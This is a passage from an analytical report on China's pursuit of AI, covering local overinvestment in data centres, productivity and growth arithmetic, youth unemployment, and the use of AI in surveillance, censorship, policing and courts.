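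Private firms come at the end of the planning chain and do most of the inventing. MERICS finds that most Chinese developers of language models rely primarily on private money. Party writers present DeepSeek, whose cheap and capable R1 model startled foreign investors in January 2025, as proof of the Chinese system. The company grew out of a hedge fund, and no ministry had picked it for a leading role, but it had received official recognition and is based in a Hangzhou technology corridor that local governments had subsidised heavily. The state seems to have been good at creating the conditions for a firm like DeepSeek to emerge, without knowing which firm it would be.

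### Why officials build too much

A Chinese mayor answers to his superiors in the Party, not to voters or shareholders, and usually has three to five years to impress them. A data centre helps him do so because it takes only a year or two to build, adds to local output during construction, and shows loyalty to a national priority. If nobody rents the computers, the loss appears under his successor. Backing an industry on Beijing's list is also safer for him, because he would bear the blame alone if he chose an unlisted one and it failed. By 2024, according to MERICS, about 9 percent of all Party and state documents mentioned AI, which made the priority clear to officials.

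Hayek wanted decisions left to people on the spot because they know local conditions. China's local officials are in that position, but they spend much of their time watching Beijing for direction. Dozens of cities then respond to the same signal, and each builds without taking the others into account.

The same problems appeared in the chip industry before they appeared in AI. The Jamestown Foundation counts more than 4,350 new semiconductor companies in the first two months of 2021, when the industry lacked experienced engineers. One venture in Wuhan promised an investment of 128 billion yuan and collapsed without producing chips for sale. Investigators later detained several managers connected with the Big Fund. Officials also oversold their successes. In 2024 the industry ministry advertised a breakthrough in chip-printing machines, but one Jamestown researcher judged that they still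 lagged well behind the world's best.

The same thing happened with computing capacity. Local governments and companies rushed to build AI data centres in 2023 and 2024, and many stood largely idle. Some were too far from their users to respond quickly, and others had chips that developers did not want or could not easily combine. In July 2025 Reuters reported that the centres typically ran at only 20 to 30 percent of capacity and that the authorities were planning a national system for selling the surplus.

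That same month, Xi publicly complained at a conference on cities that proposals always came down to artificial intelligence, computing power and new energy vehicles. He asked whether every province ought to be developing the same industries, according to Engadget's *Xi Jinping warns against China's overinvestment in EVs and AI*. In August a planning official promised to prevent "disorderly competition" in AI. Fortune (2025) noted that the government was trying to cool investors' excitement about new industries while drawing private money into older ones such as railways and pipelines.

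Xi's warnings became sharper in the winter. In December, according to The Star's *China's Xi warns officials against chasing 'reckless' GDP* (2025), he attacked inflated growth figures and said that officials who deploy resources "without careful consideration" must be held strictly accountable. Transport Topics' *Xi Warns Officials Against Superficial Economic Gains* reported that fixed-asset investment across the economy had fallen 2.6 percent in the first eleven months of the year, which must have made the few approved growth industries more tempting. On 12 January 2026, according to Asia Society's *China 5*, he told the Party's discipline inspectors to make sure officials carried out his policy on "new quality productive forces", his term for growth driven by technology, in ways suited to local conditions. Eight days later, in his speech at the Central Party School, he warned officials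 not to "blindly or recklessly rush in all at once". He probably had to repeat the instruction this often because officials were not obeying it.

In that January speech, Tom's Hardware reported, Xi also called for a "whole-of-nation" effort to break through technical bottlenecks. This is compatible with his warnings, which concerned waste, debt and duplication rather than the danger of the technology itself. If provincial officials did as he asked, money, chips and electricity would move from half-empty local data centres to the laboratories best able to use them, and China's most advanced AI would probably arrive sooner.

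## Growth and productivity as the economy slows

Local officials in China used to produce growth through construction. They sold land to developers, borrowed against future land sales and built roads to the new flats. That method has largely stopped working, which is one reason so many officials have turned to AI. The leadership has told both foreign economists and its own officials that it hopes AI will let each worker and machine produce more. So far there is little evidence that AI has raised Chinese productivity. AI may also worsen youth unemployment and weak household spending, which are already problems for the Party.

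### An economy short of workers and buyers

China's economy grew by 5 percent in 2025, and the government lowered its growth target for 2026 from "around 5 percent" to 4.5 to 5 percent. Growth was 5.0 percent in the first quarter of 2026, 4.3 in the second and 4.5 in the third, according to official figures reported by the state news site 中国网 in *国家统计局：前三季度国内生产总值1071071亿元，同比增长4.6%* (2026). The International Monetary Fund expects growth to fall further, to 3.4 percent by 2030. Its regular review of the economy, *People's Republic of China 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2026), attributes the decline to a shrinking labour force, falling returns on investment, and slower productivity growth as China catches up with the best foreign technology.

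The property slump has caused much of the slowdown. The IMF estimates that housing investment fell from 12.3 percent of GDP in 2020 to 6.1 percent in 2025, and property investment dropped by another 20.6 percent in the first nine months of 2026. Local governments lost much of their income from land sales but still have their debts. The IMF puts government debt at about 127 percent of GDP in 2025, including what local governments borrowed through companies set up for the purpose. Chinese officials reject that definition and give a figure of 68.7 percent for 2024.

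Household spending is growing too slowly to make up the difference. Retail sales of consumer goods rose by only 1.1 percent in the first nine months of 2026, while exports rose by 16.4 percent, so China depends on foreign buyers more than its leaders would like. Its working-age population is also shrinking. About 858 million people were aged 16 to 59 at the end of 2024, well below the peak of the early 2010s. The government began raising the retirement age in 2025, which the IMF expects to add 0.2 percentage points to annual growth until 2030.

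### Why growth matters to an unelected party

Chinese citizens cannot vote out the government and keep the political system, as voters in a democracy can, so a long slump reflects on both the Party and the system. The Party relies on what political scientists call performance legitimacy. It asks for obedience in return for results, and rising incomes have been the most visible result since 1978. Growth also funds pensions, police and the army, makes old debts easier to manage, and lets officials give to one group without taking from another.

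Growth has fallen by about half since 2010 without visibly weakening the Party's hold on the country, so the Party may not need a particular growth rate to survive. But in 2020 its leaders committed to the goal of raising GDP per head to the level of a "moderately developed country" by 2035. They gave no number, though Xi said it was entirely possible to double either the economy or income per head in those fifteen years.

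Doubling the economy in fifteen years takes average growth of 4.7 percent a year. China managed about 5.4 percent a year from 2021 to 2025, so it needs about 4.4 percent a year from 2026 to 2035. Doubling income per head takes slightly less growth, because the population is shrinking. If the IMF's projections to 2030 are right, growth would have to rise again afterwards, to about 4.9 percent a year, for the economy to double by 2035. Leaders who mean to keep the promise therefore need a new source of growth within a few years.

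### How much AI would have to add

Economists separate the sources of growth with a short equation. Suppose that output depends on capital (machines, buildings and roads), on labour, and on how well the country uses both. Then:

output growth = productivity growth + α × capital growth + (1 − α) × labour growth

The number α measures how strongly output responds to capital. If α is 0.5, a 1 percent increase in capital raises output by 0.5 percent. Economists usually estimate α from the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital, and their estimates for China are often about 0.5. They don't measure productivity growth directly. They subtract the contributions of capital and labour from output growth and call the remainder growth in total factor productivity. This remainder includes the effects of new technology, better management and better schooling, as well as any errors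 in the other figures. The Economist's *Xi Jinping’s focus on total factor productivity reshapes China economy* gives the example of a clothing boss who raised his seamstresses' output by 20 percent by playing them music.

If α is 0.5, and capital grows by 5 percent a year while labour shrinks by 0.4 percent, capital adds 2.5 percentage points to growth and labour subtracts 0.2, leaving 2.3. To grow by 4.5 percent, China would need the other 2.2 points from productivity. If AI added half a point a year, it would supply less than a quarter of that.

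| Growth wanted | Capital growth | From capital and labour | Needed from productivity | Share covered by an AI gain of 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | 5% | 2.3 points | 2.2 points | 23% |
| 4.5% | 4% | 1.8 points | 2.7 points | 19% |
| 3.4% | 5% | 2.3 points | 1.1 points | 45% |

The labour figure is realistic. *A shift-share analysis of productivity growth* (Xia, 2026), a research note for the Spanish bank BBVA, reports that employment fell from 762 million to 747 million over roughly five years, or 0.4 percent a year. The capital figure is an assumption, and a generous one if investment keeps shrinking. Total fixed-asset investment fell by 7.2 percent in the first nine months of 2026.

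The IMF projects 3.4 percent growth for 2030, and doubling the economy by 2035 takes about 4.4 percent a year, so an extra half point would close half of that gap. The effect might eventually be larger, because higher productivity makes new machines more profitable. If firms invest until capital grows as fast as output, then with α at 0.5 each half point of productivity growth adds a full point to economic growth. But that would take many years and a great deal of extra investment, in a country where much of the recent investment has earned poor returns.

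It is hard to say how fast China's productivity is growing. The most widely used estimates come from the Penn World Table, an academic database. According to The Economist, the table's 2021 edition showed China's total factor productivity shrinking between 2009 and 2019, which put the country 83rd of 118. The October 2025 edition shows it growing by 2.3 percent a year over the same decade, the sixth-fastest rate in the world.

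China moved up only because the compilers had replaced GDP estimates by the economist Harry Wu with the official ones. Wu measures industry by physical output, such as tonnes of coal and metres of cloth, and assumes that output per worker in services like education and health care does not grow. The official figures imply that it grows by 5 to 6 percent a year. Wu's assumption is probably too harsh, and his physical measures miss improvements in quality. But the official statistics are also disputed. Xia notes that the research firm Rhodium Group thinks the economy shrank in 2022, a year for which the government reported growth.

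If productivity is in fact growing by 2.3 percent a year and continues to, China can reach 4.5 percent on the assumptions above without AI. If Wu is closer to the truth, even a large gain from AI would leave the target out of reach. Many of the officials who report to the leadership gain from reporting high numbers, so leaders may not know which figures are right, though The Economist supposes they do. Even the newer series shows productivity growth slowing, so either set of figures gives leaders a reason to look for new sources of growth.

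### New quality productive forces

Xi began calling technology-driven growth "new quality productive forces" (新质生产力) in September 2023, on a tour of the declining industrial north-east. Marxists use "productive forces" for the workers, tools and materials with which a society produces things, and hold that when these change enough, ownership and authority have to change too. "New quality" means that the forces are of a new kind, rather than more of the same labour and construction.

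In 2024 Xi said that a rise in total factor productivity was the "hallmark" of "new quality productive forces", The Economist reports. Economists can therefore test this slogan, which is seldom true of party slogans, but the government rarely publishes an official figure for total factor productivity.

It publishes other numbers instead. Officials credited "new growth drivers" with more than 40 percent of growth in the first nine months of 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's GDP expands 4.5 pct year on year in Q3* (2026). High-tech manufacturing grew by 14.3 percent over the period, and lithium-ion battery output by 39.5 percent. These figures show which industries are growing, but not why. A battery maker that doubles its output by doubling its workforce and machines adds to the growth of the new drivers without raising productivity.

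Marxist doctrine still matters because it commits the Party to developing the productive forces. The State Council opened its AI Plus programme by promising "revolutionary leaps" in these forces and deep changes in the relations of production. An official who wanted to hold back AI on safety grounds would have to justify obstructing that goal.

### What AI Plus tells officials to do

The programme itself, the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), sets tasks in each of its six fields:

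- **Science and technology:** large models and shared datasets for research, and a quicker path from discovery to product.
- **Industry:** AI in design, testing, production and services. Farming is included, with AI-assisted breeding, drones and smart machinery.
- **Consumption:** smart cars, phones, home devices and robots, along with assistants and companionship apps.
- **People's livelihoods:** work, schooling, medicine and care of the old.
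- **Governance:** city management, government paperwork and public security.
- **Global cooperation:** open models, help for poorer countries and support for UN-led rules.

China aims for new smart devices and AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks, to reach a "penetration rate" of 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. It also wants the "intelligent economy" to be a major source of growth by 2030. By 2035, the target year for the income goal, it plans to have fully entered a new stage of intelligent economy and smart society.

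The National Development and Reform Commission coordinates the work, and every ministry and province has to carry out its share. Plans for single industries followed, including one for power and fuel, the National Development and Reform Commission and National Energy Administration's *Promoting the High-Quality Development of “Artificial Intelligence+” Energy* (2025). Under the plan for factories, *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, translated by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, officials are to choose 1,000 enterprises as examples for others to copy. The plan also provides for the deep use of three to five general-purpose AI models in manufacturing. Safety comes last among the eight supporting tasks in the State Council's text, which lists faults that a factory manager would also want fixed, such as opaque models, hallucinations and biased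 algorithms.

The State Council did not say what the 70 percent is a percentage of. It could be people, firms or devices sold, and officials will probably pick whichever is easiest. If most people carried a phone with an AI assistant, China might come close to the target without producing any more steel, software or medical care. By late 2026 officials were mostly reporting related quantities, such as robot output, rather than progress towards the 70 percent.

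### Heavy use and thin evidence of productivity

AI use in China grew about 1,400 times in a little over two years, from 100 billion tokens a day at the start of 2024 to 140 trillion in March 2026, based on Citigroup's figures. A token is a word or part of a word that a language model reads or writes. Economic growth slowed slightly over the same period, but this doesn't show that AI is useless, because token counts are a poor measure of productivity. An agent may use a thousand times as many tokens as a simple chatbot on one task, and some tokens are used for jokes and homework.

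Sales are a better guide because they show that customers think the product is worth paying for. The industry ministry put the sales of China's core AI industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, equal to just under 1 percent of GDP. That comparison overstates the industry's share of the economy, since sales include the cost of components, which GDP counts only once. Wood Mackenzie's *China economic focus July 2026* (2026) forecasts that the core industry will grow by 30 percent in 2026 but still describes it as a small part of the economy. The model developers earn little. Zhipu's listing prospectus showed revenue of about 312 million yuan in 2024 and a loss of nearly 3 billion. Yao Shunyu's complaint that Chinese businesses won't pay much for software seems to have some basis.

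Yicai's opinion piece *AI Could Add Up to 0.5 Percentage Point to China’s GDP Growth* (2026) estimates that AI is adding 0.3 to 0.5 points to growth in 2025 and 2026. The gain it describes comes from spending on AI, growth in related industries, and exports of AI products. When a company builds a data centre, GDP rises that year even if the computers are never put to productive use. The half point in the growth equation has to come from producing more with the same workers and machines, which the article does not measure.

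Factories have the longest record of automation. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 295,000 new industrial robots in China in 2024, more than half the world's total, and Chinese output of such robots rose by 29.1 percent in the first nine months of 2026. Most of these machines repeat programmed movements and rely little on advanced AI. But if automation alone were enough to raise productivity, Chinese manufacturing should show the gains.

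Xia's analysis of China's economic censuses suggests that output per worker grew more slowly between 2018 and 2023 than in the previous five years in 21 of 31 manufacturing industries, including steel, cement, textiles and food processing. Only eight industries had both faster growth in output per worker and a rising share of workers. Faster growth in services made up for most of the loss.

In Xia's totals, output per worker rises by 43.8 percent in the later period, almost as much as in the earlier one. But official growth rates and his own employment figures imply a rise of roughly 30 percent, so his totals may include some price changes. The slowdown in manufacturing is at least consistent with the IMF's view. The data end in 2023, before most firms had tried a language model. The next economic census, due in 2028, should allow the first broad before-and-after comparison.

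Chinese officials nevertheless told the IMF's team in December 2025 that they expected the wide use of AI to raise productivity growth "significantly", above all in services. This is better evidence of a growth motive than most speeches, because the officials were explaining an economic forecast to economists who could question it. Gains in services are plausible, since much office work is in that sector and robots have done the least there. However, the World Bank (2026) calls the effect of AI on productivity worldwide highly uncertain.

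### AI and jobs

In August 2026, the urban unemployment rate for Chinese aged 16 to 24, excluding students, was 18.9 percent. This equalled the rate for August 2025, according to Milliyet's *Çin'de genç işsizlik oranı eylülde azaldı* (2026), although Cheng (2026) called it a record in *China's Youth Unemployment Hits Record High*, a report for the business magazine Caixin. The Milliyet report, in Turkish, also puts the year's university graduates at about 12.7 million. Statisticians published a higher rate, 21.3 percent, in the summer of 2023, then suspended the series and brought it back without students.

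China's youth unemployment rate fell to 17.2 percent in October, as it usually does once graduates have settled, 聯合新聞網's *兩連降！大陸10月青年失業率降至17.2%* (2026) reports. Among people aged 30 to 59 it was 3.9 percent. These figures don't show that AI is to blame. Youth unemployment was just as high a year earlier, when far fewer firms used AI agents, and weak demand would hurt new entrants in any case. But with youth unemployment already this high, the Party has little room to absorb more job losses if AI starts to replace junior staff.

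Ageing should make automation easier to accept, since China will have fewer workers to displace, but graduates looking for work want different jobs from the ones retirees are leaving. Many retirees are leaving farms, building sites and production lines, where robots can help fill the gap. Graduates want to write code, keep accounts, design advertisements and answer customers, which are the tasks language models do best.

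Experience with robots gives some idea of what displaced workers face. The economists Osea Giuntella, Yi Lu and Tianyi Wang followed Chinese households and compared workers who were more and less exposed to industrial robots. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure lowered employment by 7.5 percent and hourly pay by 9 percent, and less educated workers fared worst. The most exposed workers took more training and retired earlier. Graduates may fare better or worse with language models, but retraining did not protect everyone exposed to robots.

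The officials who wrote AI Plus knew that AI could eliminate jobs. The State Council told officials to favour AI agents in dangerous jobs and in jobs that employers cannot fill, to use AI to assess risks to employment, and to steer innovation towards fields that create work. But it set percentage targets only for AI adoption, so an official who lets a call centre replace half its staff with AI may be helping to meet his most visible target.

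The government sets its job targets for the economy as a whole. It wants more than 12 million new urban jobs in 2026 and an urban unemployment rate of around 5.5 percent, according to Xinhua's *China's job market remains stable, urban unemployment rate continues to fall* (2026). The actual rate was 5.1 percent in October, so officials can report success on employment even while more than one in six young people looking for work cannot find any.

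Their main remedy is training. A State Council body on employment issued 18 measures, including special AI courses, and 聯合新聞網 reports that provinces such as Sichuan and Liaoning have their own training plans. In January 2026 the labour ministry promised a policy document on AI's effects on employment. Liu Qingfeng, a member of the national legislature and chairman of iFlytek, a company that sells AI, had already gone further in March 2025, proposing special unemployment insurance for people who lose their jobs to AI.

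Labour arbitrators, who hear disputes before the courts do, have given some protection to people who already have jobs. In December 2025 the Beijing authorities publicised the case of a man who had collected map data by hand until his employer automated the task and dismissed him. Chinese law lets an employer end a contract after a "major change in the objective circumstances", such as a forced relocation. The arbitrators ruled the dismissal unlawful because adopting AI was the company's own choice and so could not count as such a change. The company should first have tried to renegotiate his contract, retrain him or move him to another post.

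Rulings like this make replacing people more expensive without forbidding it. Firms can still stop hiring, and graduates who were never hired have no contract to defend. Some employers may even become more reluctant to hire young people because dismissing them later would be costly. The ruling shows that Chinese officials will make automation more expensive when they fear unrest over dismissals, but they have not asked companies to adopt AI more slowly.

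### Who would buy the extra output

The growth equation describes what an economy can produce and leaves out whether anyone will buy it. The IMF estimates that China's output was 1 percent below its potential in 2025, and BNP Paribas' *Eco Perspectives* reports that manufacturers were using only about 75 percent of their capacity late that year. If a factory already has idle machines for lack of orders, AI that lets it make more will mostly leave more machines idle, or help it cut prices and staff.

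Replacing workers can make the shortage of buyers worse. Suppose a company replaces ten clerks and saves a million yuan a year in wages, most of which the clerks used to spend. If the owners save the money, demand falls. If they use it to cut prices or buy servers, customers or the server maker's staff have more to spend. The effect on demand depends on how much of the gain reaches people who will spend it. AMRO's *Annual Consultation Report on China 2025* (2026), by an economic research office that serves governments in East and South-East Asia, concludes that stronger consumption in China depends on workers getting a larger share of national income. AI that mainly replaces workers would tend to reduce that share.

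Foreign buyers have eased the problem for now. AI-related goods, a broad category that includes chips, power equipment and consumer electronics, made up 20.3 percent of China's exports in 2025, according to Citigroup, and exports of them grew by 34.8 percent in the first five months of 2026. Much of this demand exists because companies abroad are building data centres. China would earn this money even if its own businesses didn't use AI, and would lose some of it if foreign companies stopped building. The IMF also doubts that an economy this large can keep relying on exports while its trading partners raise tariffs.

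The IMF advises China to spend more on households. It estimates that higher social spending, together with easier access to city services for rural migrants, could raise consumption by up to 3 percent of GDP. It also argues that cutting poorly targeted support for industry would raise productivity. Chinese leaders say they agree about consumption. Yet in 2025 they added only about 0.1 percent of GDP to a scheme that helps people replace cars and appliances, and less than that to basic pensions and health insurance. In the same year they set up a venture capital fund meant to mobilise up to a trillion yuan, about 0.8 percent of GDP, for priority industries. The sums are not strictly comparable, because the fund will invest over many years and much of the money will come from other investors. But a government that wanted only growth would probably have given households more. China's leaders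 prefer growth that also gives the country its own chips, robots and models, even where economists tell them that a different policy would produce more growth.

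## Surveillance, censorship and domestic control

A slowing economy gives the Party more people to worry about, such as jobless graduates, unpaid building workers and families still waiting for flats they have paid for. AI can help the police find and follow these people, and sometimes stop them from gathering. Chinese police forces have been buying AI since at least 2013, and they buy more after local unrest, which is good evidence that officials buy it to maintain control. It is less clear that this motive explains China's pursuit of advanced AI, since much simpler software can do most of these tasks.

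### What rulers cannot find out

If a government punishes its critics, people hide what they think of it. The economist Timur Kuran called this preference falsification. Harsher punishment protects a ruler by frightening more people into silence, but it also leaves him knowing even less about how much support he has. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma.

A standard example from the theory of protest shows why this is dangerous for him. Ten people dislike the government, and each will join a protest once enough others have. One needs nobody else, one needs a single companion, one needs two, and so on up to nine. The boldest goes out alone, the next follows, and soon all ten are in the street. But if the person who needed one companion needs two instead, the boldest goes out and nobody follows. A police officer who could read all ten minds would find almost the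 same discontent in both cases.

Lower officials hide things too, because a county chief who reports a protest invites questions about its cause. One argument for letting newspapers cover local unrest, mentioned in *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), is that Beijing learns from the coverage what local governments would rather conceal.

The Party once kept track of people through the work units most city residents belonged to, a household registration system that tied them to one place, and secret political files. According to *China's Algorithms of Repression*, Human Rights Watch's 2019 study of police software, these methods worked less well after 1979, when people began to move and to work for private firms. The protests of 1989 then convinced the leadership that it needed to watch a more mobile society more closely. Around 2000, the police ministry launched the Golden Shield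 Project to connect police databases across the country, and in 2003 it began to adopt "intelligence-led policing", a model from Britain.

Cameras and phone records may help solve the information problem, because they show what people do without anyone having to ask what they think. But people also change what they do when they know the police are watching. Many former residents of Xinjiang told Human Rights Watch that they avoided saying anything of substance to others.

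### From a camera to a police visit

A surveillance system has to collect data, identify the people in it, link each person's records, raise an alert and get an officer to act. If one of these steps fails, the earlier work is mostly wasted.

China's national camera programmes, Skynet in the cities and Sharp Eyes in the countryside, collect much of the surveillance data. Facial recognition became reliable only in the 2010s. The software turns a face into a list of numbers that changes little with light or angle, then looks for a similar list among those made from photographs on file. A match gives the police an identity number, which links the face to a phone, a car and an address.

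*The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute paid for by the Human Rights Foundation, describes how this works in Pudong, a district of Shanghai. Pudong's "City Brain", launched in 2018, tracks 150 indicators, including emergency calls, visitors to parks and rubbish left in the wrong place. Western reporters counted at least 290,000 connected cameras in 2021. In one town in the district, the government ordered software to detect illegally parked cars and raise an alarm when crowds gathered, without specifying what kind of crowd. The town can pass these alarms up to the district.

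Officials present these systems as a public service and a defence against crime, and they are partly right. A police newspaper reported in 2020 that Hangzhou's system had recognised a fugitive in the street and officers had arrested him within 17 minutes. Police can also use the same equipment against protesters. In late 2022, after demonstrations against Covid lockdowns, police visited the homes of protesters who had covered their faces and had never spoken to an officer.

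### The policing platform in Xinjiang

More is known about the Integrated Joint Operations Platform than about any similar Chinese system. Police use it in Xinjiang, a north-western region that is home to some 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app that connects officers to the platform and hired Cure53, a Berlin security company, to reverse-engineer it. The researchers could not log in or connect to the central computers, so they could see the tasks the app assigned to officers but not how the central system selected its targets.

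The app prompts officers to record a person's height, blood type, car and political affiliation, and whether the person uses any of 51 internet tools that the authorities consider suspicious, including WhatsApp. The platform adds data from cameras, checkpoints and devices that detect nearby phones and computers, and files everything under the person's identity number. It raises an alert if someone uses more electricity than normal, carries a phone registered to another person, or leaves their home area without permission. An officer then receives an "investigative mission" to question the person or their relatives. The officer may also search the person's phone, and reports whether the person seems suspicious. Some of those flagged are sent to political education camps, which by credible estimates held up to a million people.

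Much of this appears to run on simple rules. If the driver of a car is not its registered owner, for example, the app prompts an officer to find out why. The rules create a lot of work for people. Since 2014 the regional authorities have sent 200,000 officials to visit and watch families in their homes, and one official complained that his colleagues' eyes were "tired and reddened" from keeping up with the platform.

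Beijing says it is fighting separatism, terrorism and extremism. Xinjiang did suffer deadly attacks, including the bombing of a market in Urumqi in 2014. In a March 2019 white paper, the government claimed to have arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists since 2014. Officials say their systems identify terrorists precisely. They call the camps vocational training centres and credit their policies with the absence of attacks since the end of 2016.

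Any government would want better intelligence after such attacks. But the app also treats avoiding the front door or having little to do with the neighbours as suspicious, and Human Rights Watch found that many, perhaps most, of the behaviours the app monitors have no clear connection with terrorism. The group later examined a leaked list of detainees and concluded in *China* (2020) that the programme selected people arbitrarily for possible detention.

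### Why accuracy is worth paying for

Software that looks for a few people in a large crowd will mostly flag the wrong people unless it is extremely accurate. Suppose cameras scan 10 million faces, 1,000 of which belong to wanted people, and the software recognises 99 percent of those 1,000, or 990 people. If it also wrongly matches 0.1 percent of everyone else, it raises about 10,000 false alarms, and only 9 percent of its alerts are correct.

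In general, if the software detects a share d of the W wanted people in a crowd of N, and wrongly matches a share f of the others, then:

share of alerts that are correct = dW / (dW + f(N − W))

| False-match rate | Wanted people found | False alarms | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 990 | about 10,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 990 | about 1,000 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 990 | about 100 | 91% |

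If two officers spend an hour on each alert, the worst system in the table uses about 22,000 hours of police time and the best about 2,200, and both find the same 990 people. Raising the detection rate from 99 to 99.9 percent would help much less than reducing false alerts. In the worst system, it would find nine more people and leave the share of correct alerts at about 9 percent.

Police can reduce false alarms with any system by requiring a closer match, but they then miss more of the people they want. Only a better model reduces both kinds of error. The model also has to be more accurate than the table suggests, because the software compares each face with all 1,000 photographs on the list. To wrongly match only 0.001 percent of faces, it can make no more than about one false match in 100 million comparisons.

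Predicting what people will do is harder than recognising them. Suppose 1,300 of Xinjiang's 13 million Turkic Muslims were planning violence, and a set of rules flagged 90 percent of them and 1 percent of everyone else. The rules would flag 1,170 plotters and about 130,000 innocent people, so fewer than one alert in a hundred would be correct.

The authorities in Xinjiang could tolerate errors on this scale because innocent people suffered most of the harm. They had official written instructions that those "who ought to be taken, should be taken". A police force that doesn't mind detaining the wrong people has little reason to pay for accuracy. In Shanghai, thousands of wrongful stops a day would anger residents whom the Party wants to keep content, so a more accurate model is worth more there.

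### Whether police AI reduces unrest

The best statistical evidence comes from the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, who studied whether police AI reduces unrest and whether police contracts make AI firms more inventive. Their data come from the era of face recognition and end in 2020, before chatbots arrived.

Beraja and colleagues measured unrest using a database that software compiles from news reports. It contained 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China from 2014 to 2020. They also searched nearly three million government purchase contracts for the names of 7,837 companies that make face-recognition AI, and found 28,023 contracts with the police and other security bodies.

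The economists compared each prefecture, the level of government below the province, with itself over time. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity usually varies), police purchases of AI rose by 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Something else, such as fast economic growth, might have caused both, so they also looked at unrest that they could predict from the weather combined with whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. A thunderstorm may affect whether a crowd gathers, but it gives the police no reason to buy software. With this method, the effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

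Police buy most where they expect trouble, which makes it harder to find out whether the purchases work. The economists therefore looked at weather that usually encourages unrest, and found that it had less effect where the police already owned more AI. An increase of one standard deviation in police AI cut the effect by about a quarter, and AI together with high-resolution cameras cut it by at least half. Cameras alone did not reduce it, nor did AI bought by bodies such as hospitals and schools. Police forces that bought AI also hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of the new recruits did desk jobs.

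The companies also gained. In the two years after its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, a firm produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49 percent. About five of the ten were for commercial customers. Police contracts bring in money and may give firms access to huge collections of face images, which they can also use to train software for shops and banks. These firms also became about three times as likely to start exporting, though from a very low base. The economists conclude that repression and innovation can reinforce each other, because police spending improves AI, which in turn strengthens the regime.

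The finding about unrest is weaker than the one about purchases. In two of the four versions of the main test, it meets only a looser standard of statistical significance than economists normally want. Police AI also made almost no difference in average weather, so it seems to have prevented some surges of unrest without lowering the usual level. Police forces that buy AI may also do other things to prevent protests, although the economists checked several possibilities, including police hiring and local leaders' career prospects, and none explained the result. The state also controls the Chinese press. The economists argue that censors mostly leave news of local unrest alone, but in this data, a police force that got better at suppressing such news would look as if it had got better at suppressing protest.

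The result for firms is based on a count of products, which is a poor measure of their value. The economists also compared police contracts with contracts from other government bodies in the same troubled places. In the simplest comparison, the police contracts led to about ten more products. After an adjustment for the size of the firm and the contract, the difference fell to four, which could be due to chance. The economists think this adjustment may remove part of the real effect, since larger contracts are one way police money helps. They do not claim that AI is the main source of China's political stability, or that repression is the main source of its innovation.

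Chinese companies held the top four places in a US government ranking of face-recognition accuracy, so police demand for the technology coincided with world-class products. Police demand may not bring similar success in language models, which learn mostly from text that developers can collect without police help.

### Language models as censors

Older censorship software looks for banned words, and users evade it with puns, pictures and code words. A language model can assess the meaning of a whole message, even one with no banned words. That ability matters more if the security minister is right to fear large amounts of varied, machine-written propaganda.

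Ryan and colleagues find that AI now carries out much of China's online censorship and deletes banned material within seconds. They also read more than 100 job advertisements for censors and concluded that platforms still need people to interpret satire, coded speech and sudden changes in what is politically sensitive. Software made by the search company Baidu screens all content and leaves doubtful cases to people, whose decisions help improve the software.

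Chinese law requires companies to censor their own platforms, which has created a market for tools that do it cheaply. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, all sell such tools to smaller firms. Tencent's software gives users risk scores, imposes heavier penalties on repeat offenders, and can check workplace group chats. Baidu reports that it has helped the police in more than 100 criminal cases, which it describes as fraud and cybercrime.

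The state pays for this technology directly where the market is too small. DeepSeek and most other commercial models don't handle Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian or Korean well enough to monitor opinion in those languages, and few companies would make money by improving them. The government is therefore backing models in these languages, with the stated purpose of monitoring and controlling what people write and say in them. This is better evidence of a political motive than a police force's purchase of a general-purpose chatbot, which officers may use for paperwork.

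Censorship on this scale would use little of China's computing capacity. If users wrote a billion posts a day of 100 tokens each, a model would have to process 100 billion tokens a day, less than 0.1 percent of the 140 trillion that Chinese AI systems were processing daily in March 2026. Video would need far more, but software that needs little computing power can screen most of it and pass only the doubtful clips to a larger model.

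Fergus Ryan, one of the institute's analysts, went further in an interview with IPS, *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026). The headline indicates that he thinks the state uses AI to shape what people believe as well as to delete what they write. The institute's study has more evidence of deletion and of algorithms promoting approved posts than of citizens changing their minds.

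### Police, prosecutors and judges

Many police forces announced in 2025 that they had adopted DeepSeek's models. Hangzhou added one to its City Brain in February, weeks after DeepSeek's R1 model became famous. Police in Weiyuan, a county in the poor north-western province of Gansu, said their model could analyse suspects' movements and vehicles' features. Ryan and colleagues judge that such uses are still at an early stage. As with the half-empty data centres, some of these announcements were probably meant more to impress superiors than to help catch criminals.

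Courts and prosecutors started using AI earlier. In 2022 the Supreme People's Court told all courts to develop AI systems by 2025, but said AI would only assist judges and never decide a case. Shanghai already had the "206 System", built by iFlytek, which combines records from police, prosecutors and courts. It advises on whether to arrest a suspect and how dangerous the suspect is to society. Two academics with access to the system found that it used more than 50 variables, including a suspect's job, assets and credit history. Prosecutors told defendants what the system had recommended, but not how it worked or how accurate it was.

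Shanghai's prosecutors began training language models on more than 200,000 legal documents in 2023 and added DeepSeek in March 2025. A prosecutor who disagrees with the model's recommendation to prosecute must explain why and submit a form to a superior for approval. The system therefore monitors officials as well as suspects, and makes it easier for prosecutors to agree with its recommendations.

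China has a shortage of trained lawyers and a backlog of cases, so officials have ordinary reasons to want AI's help. Anhui province reports that its system cuts the time prosecutors need to review a case by 50 to 70 percent. Brazil, which has a similar backlog, has more than 140 AI programs in its courts. China differs in that the Party controls the police, prosecutors and judges, and has made no comparable effort to give defence lawyers AI tools.

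### Whether control requires advanced AI

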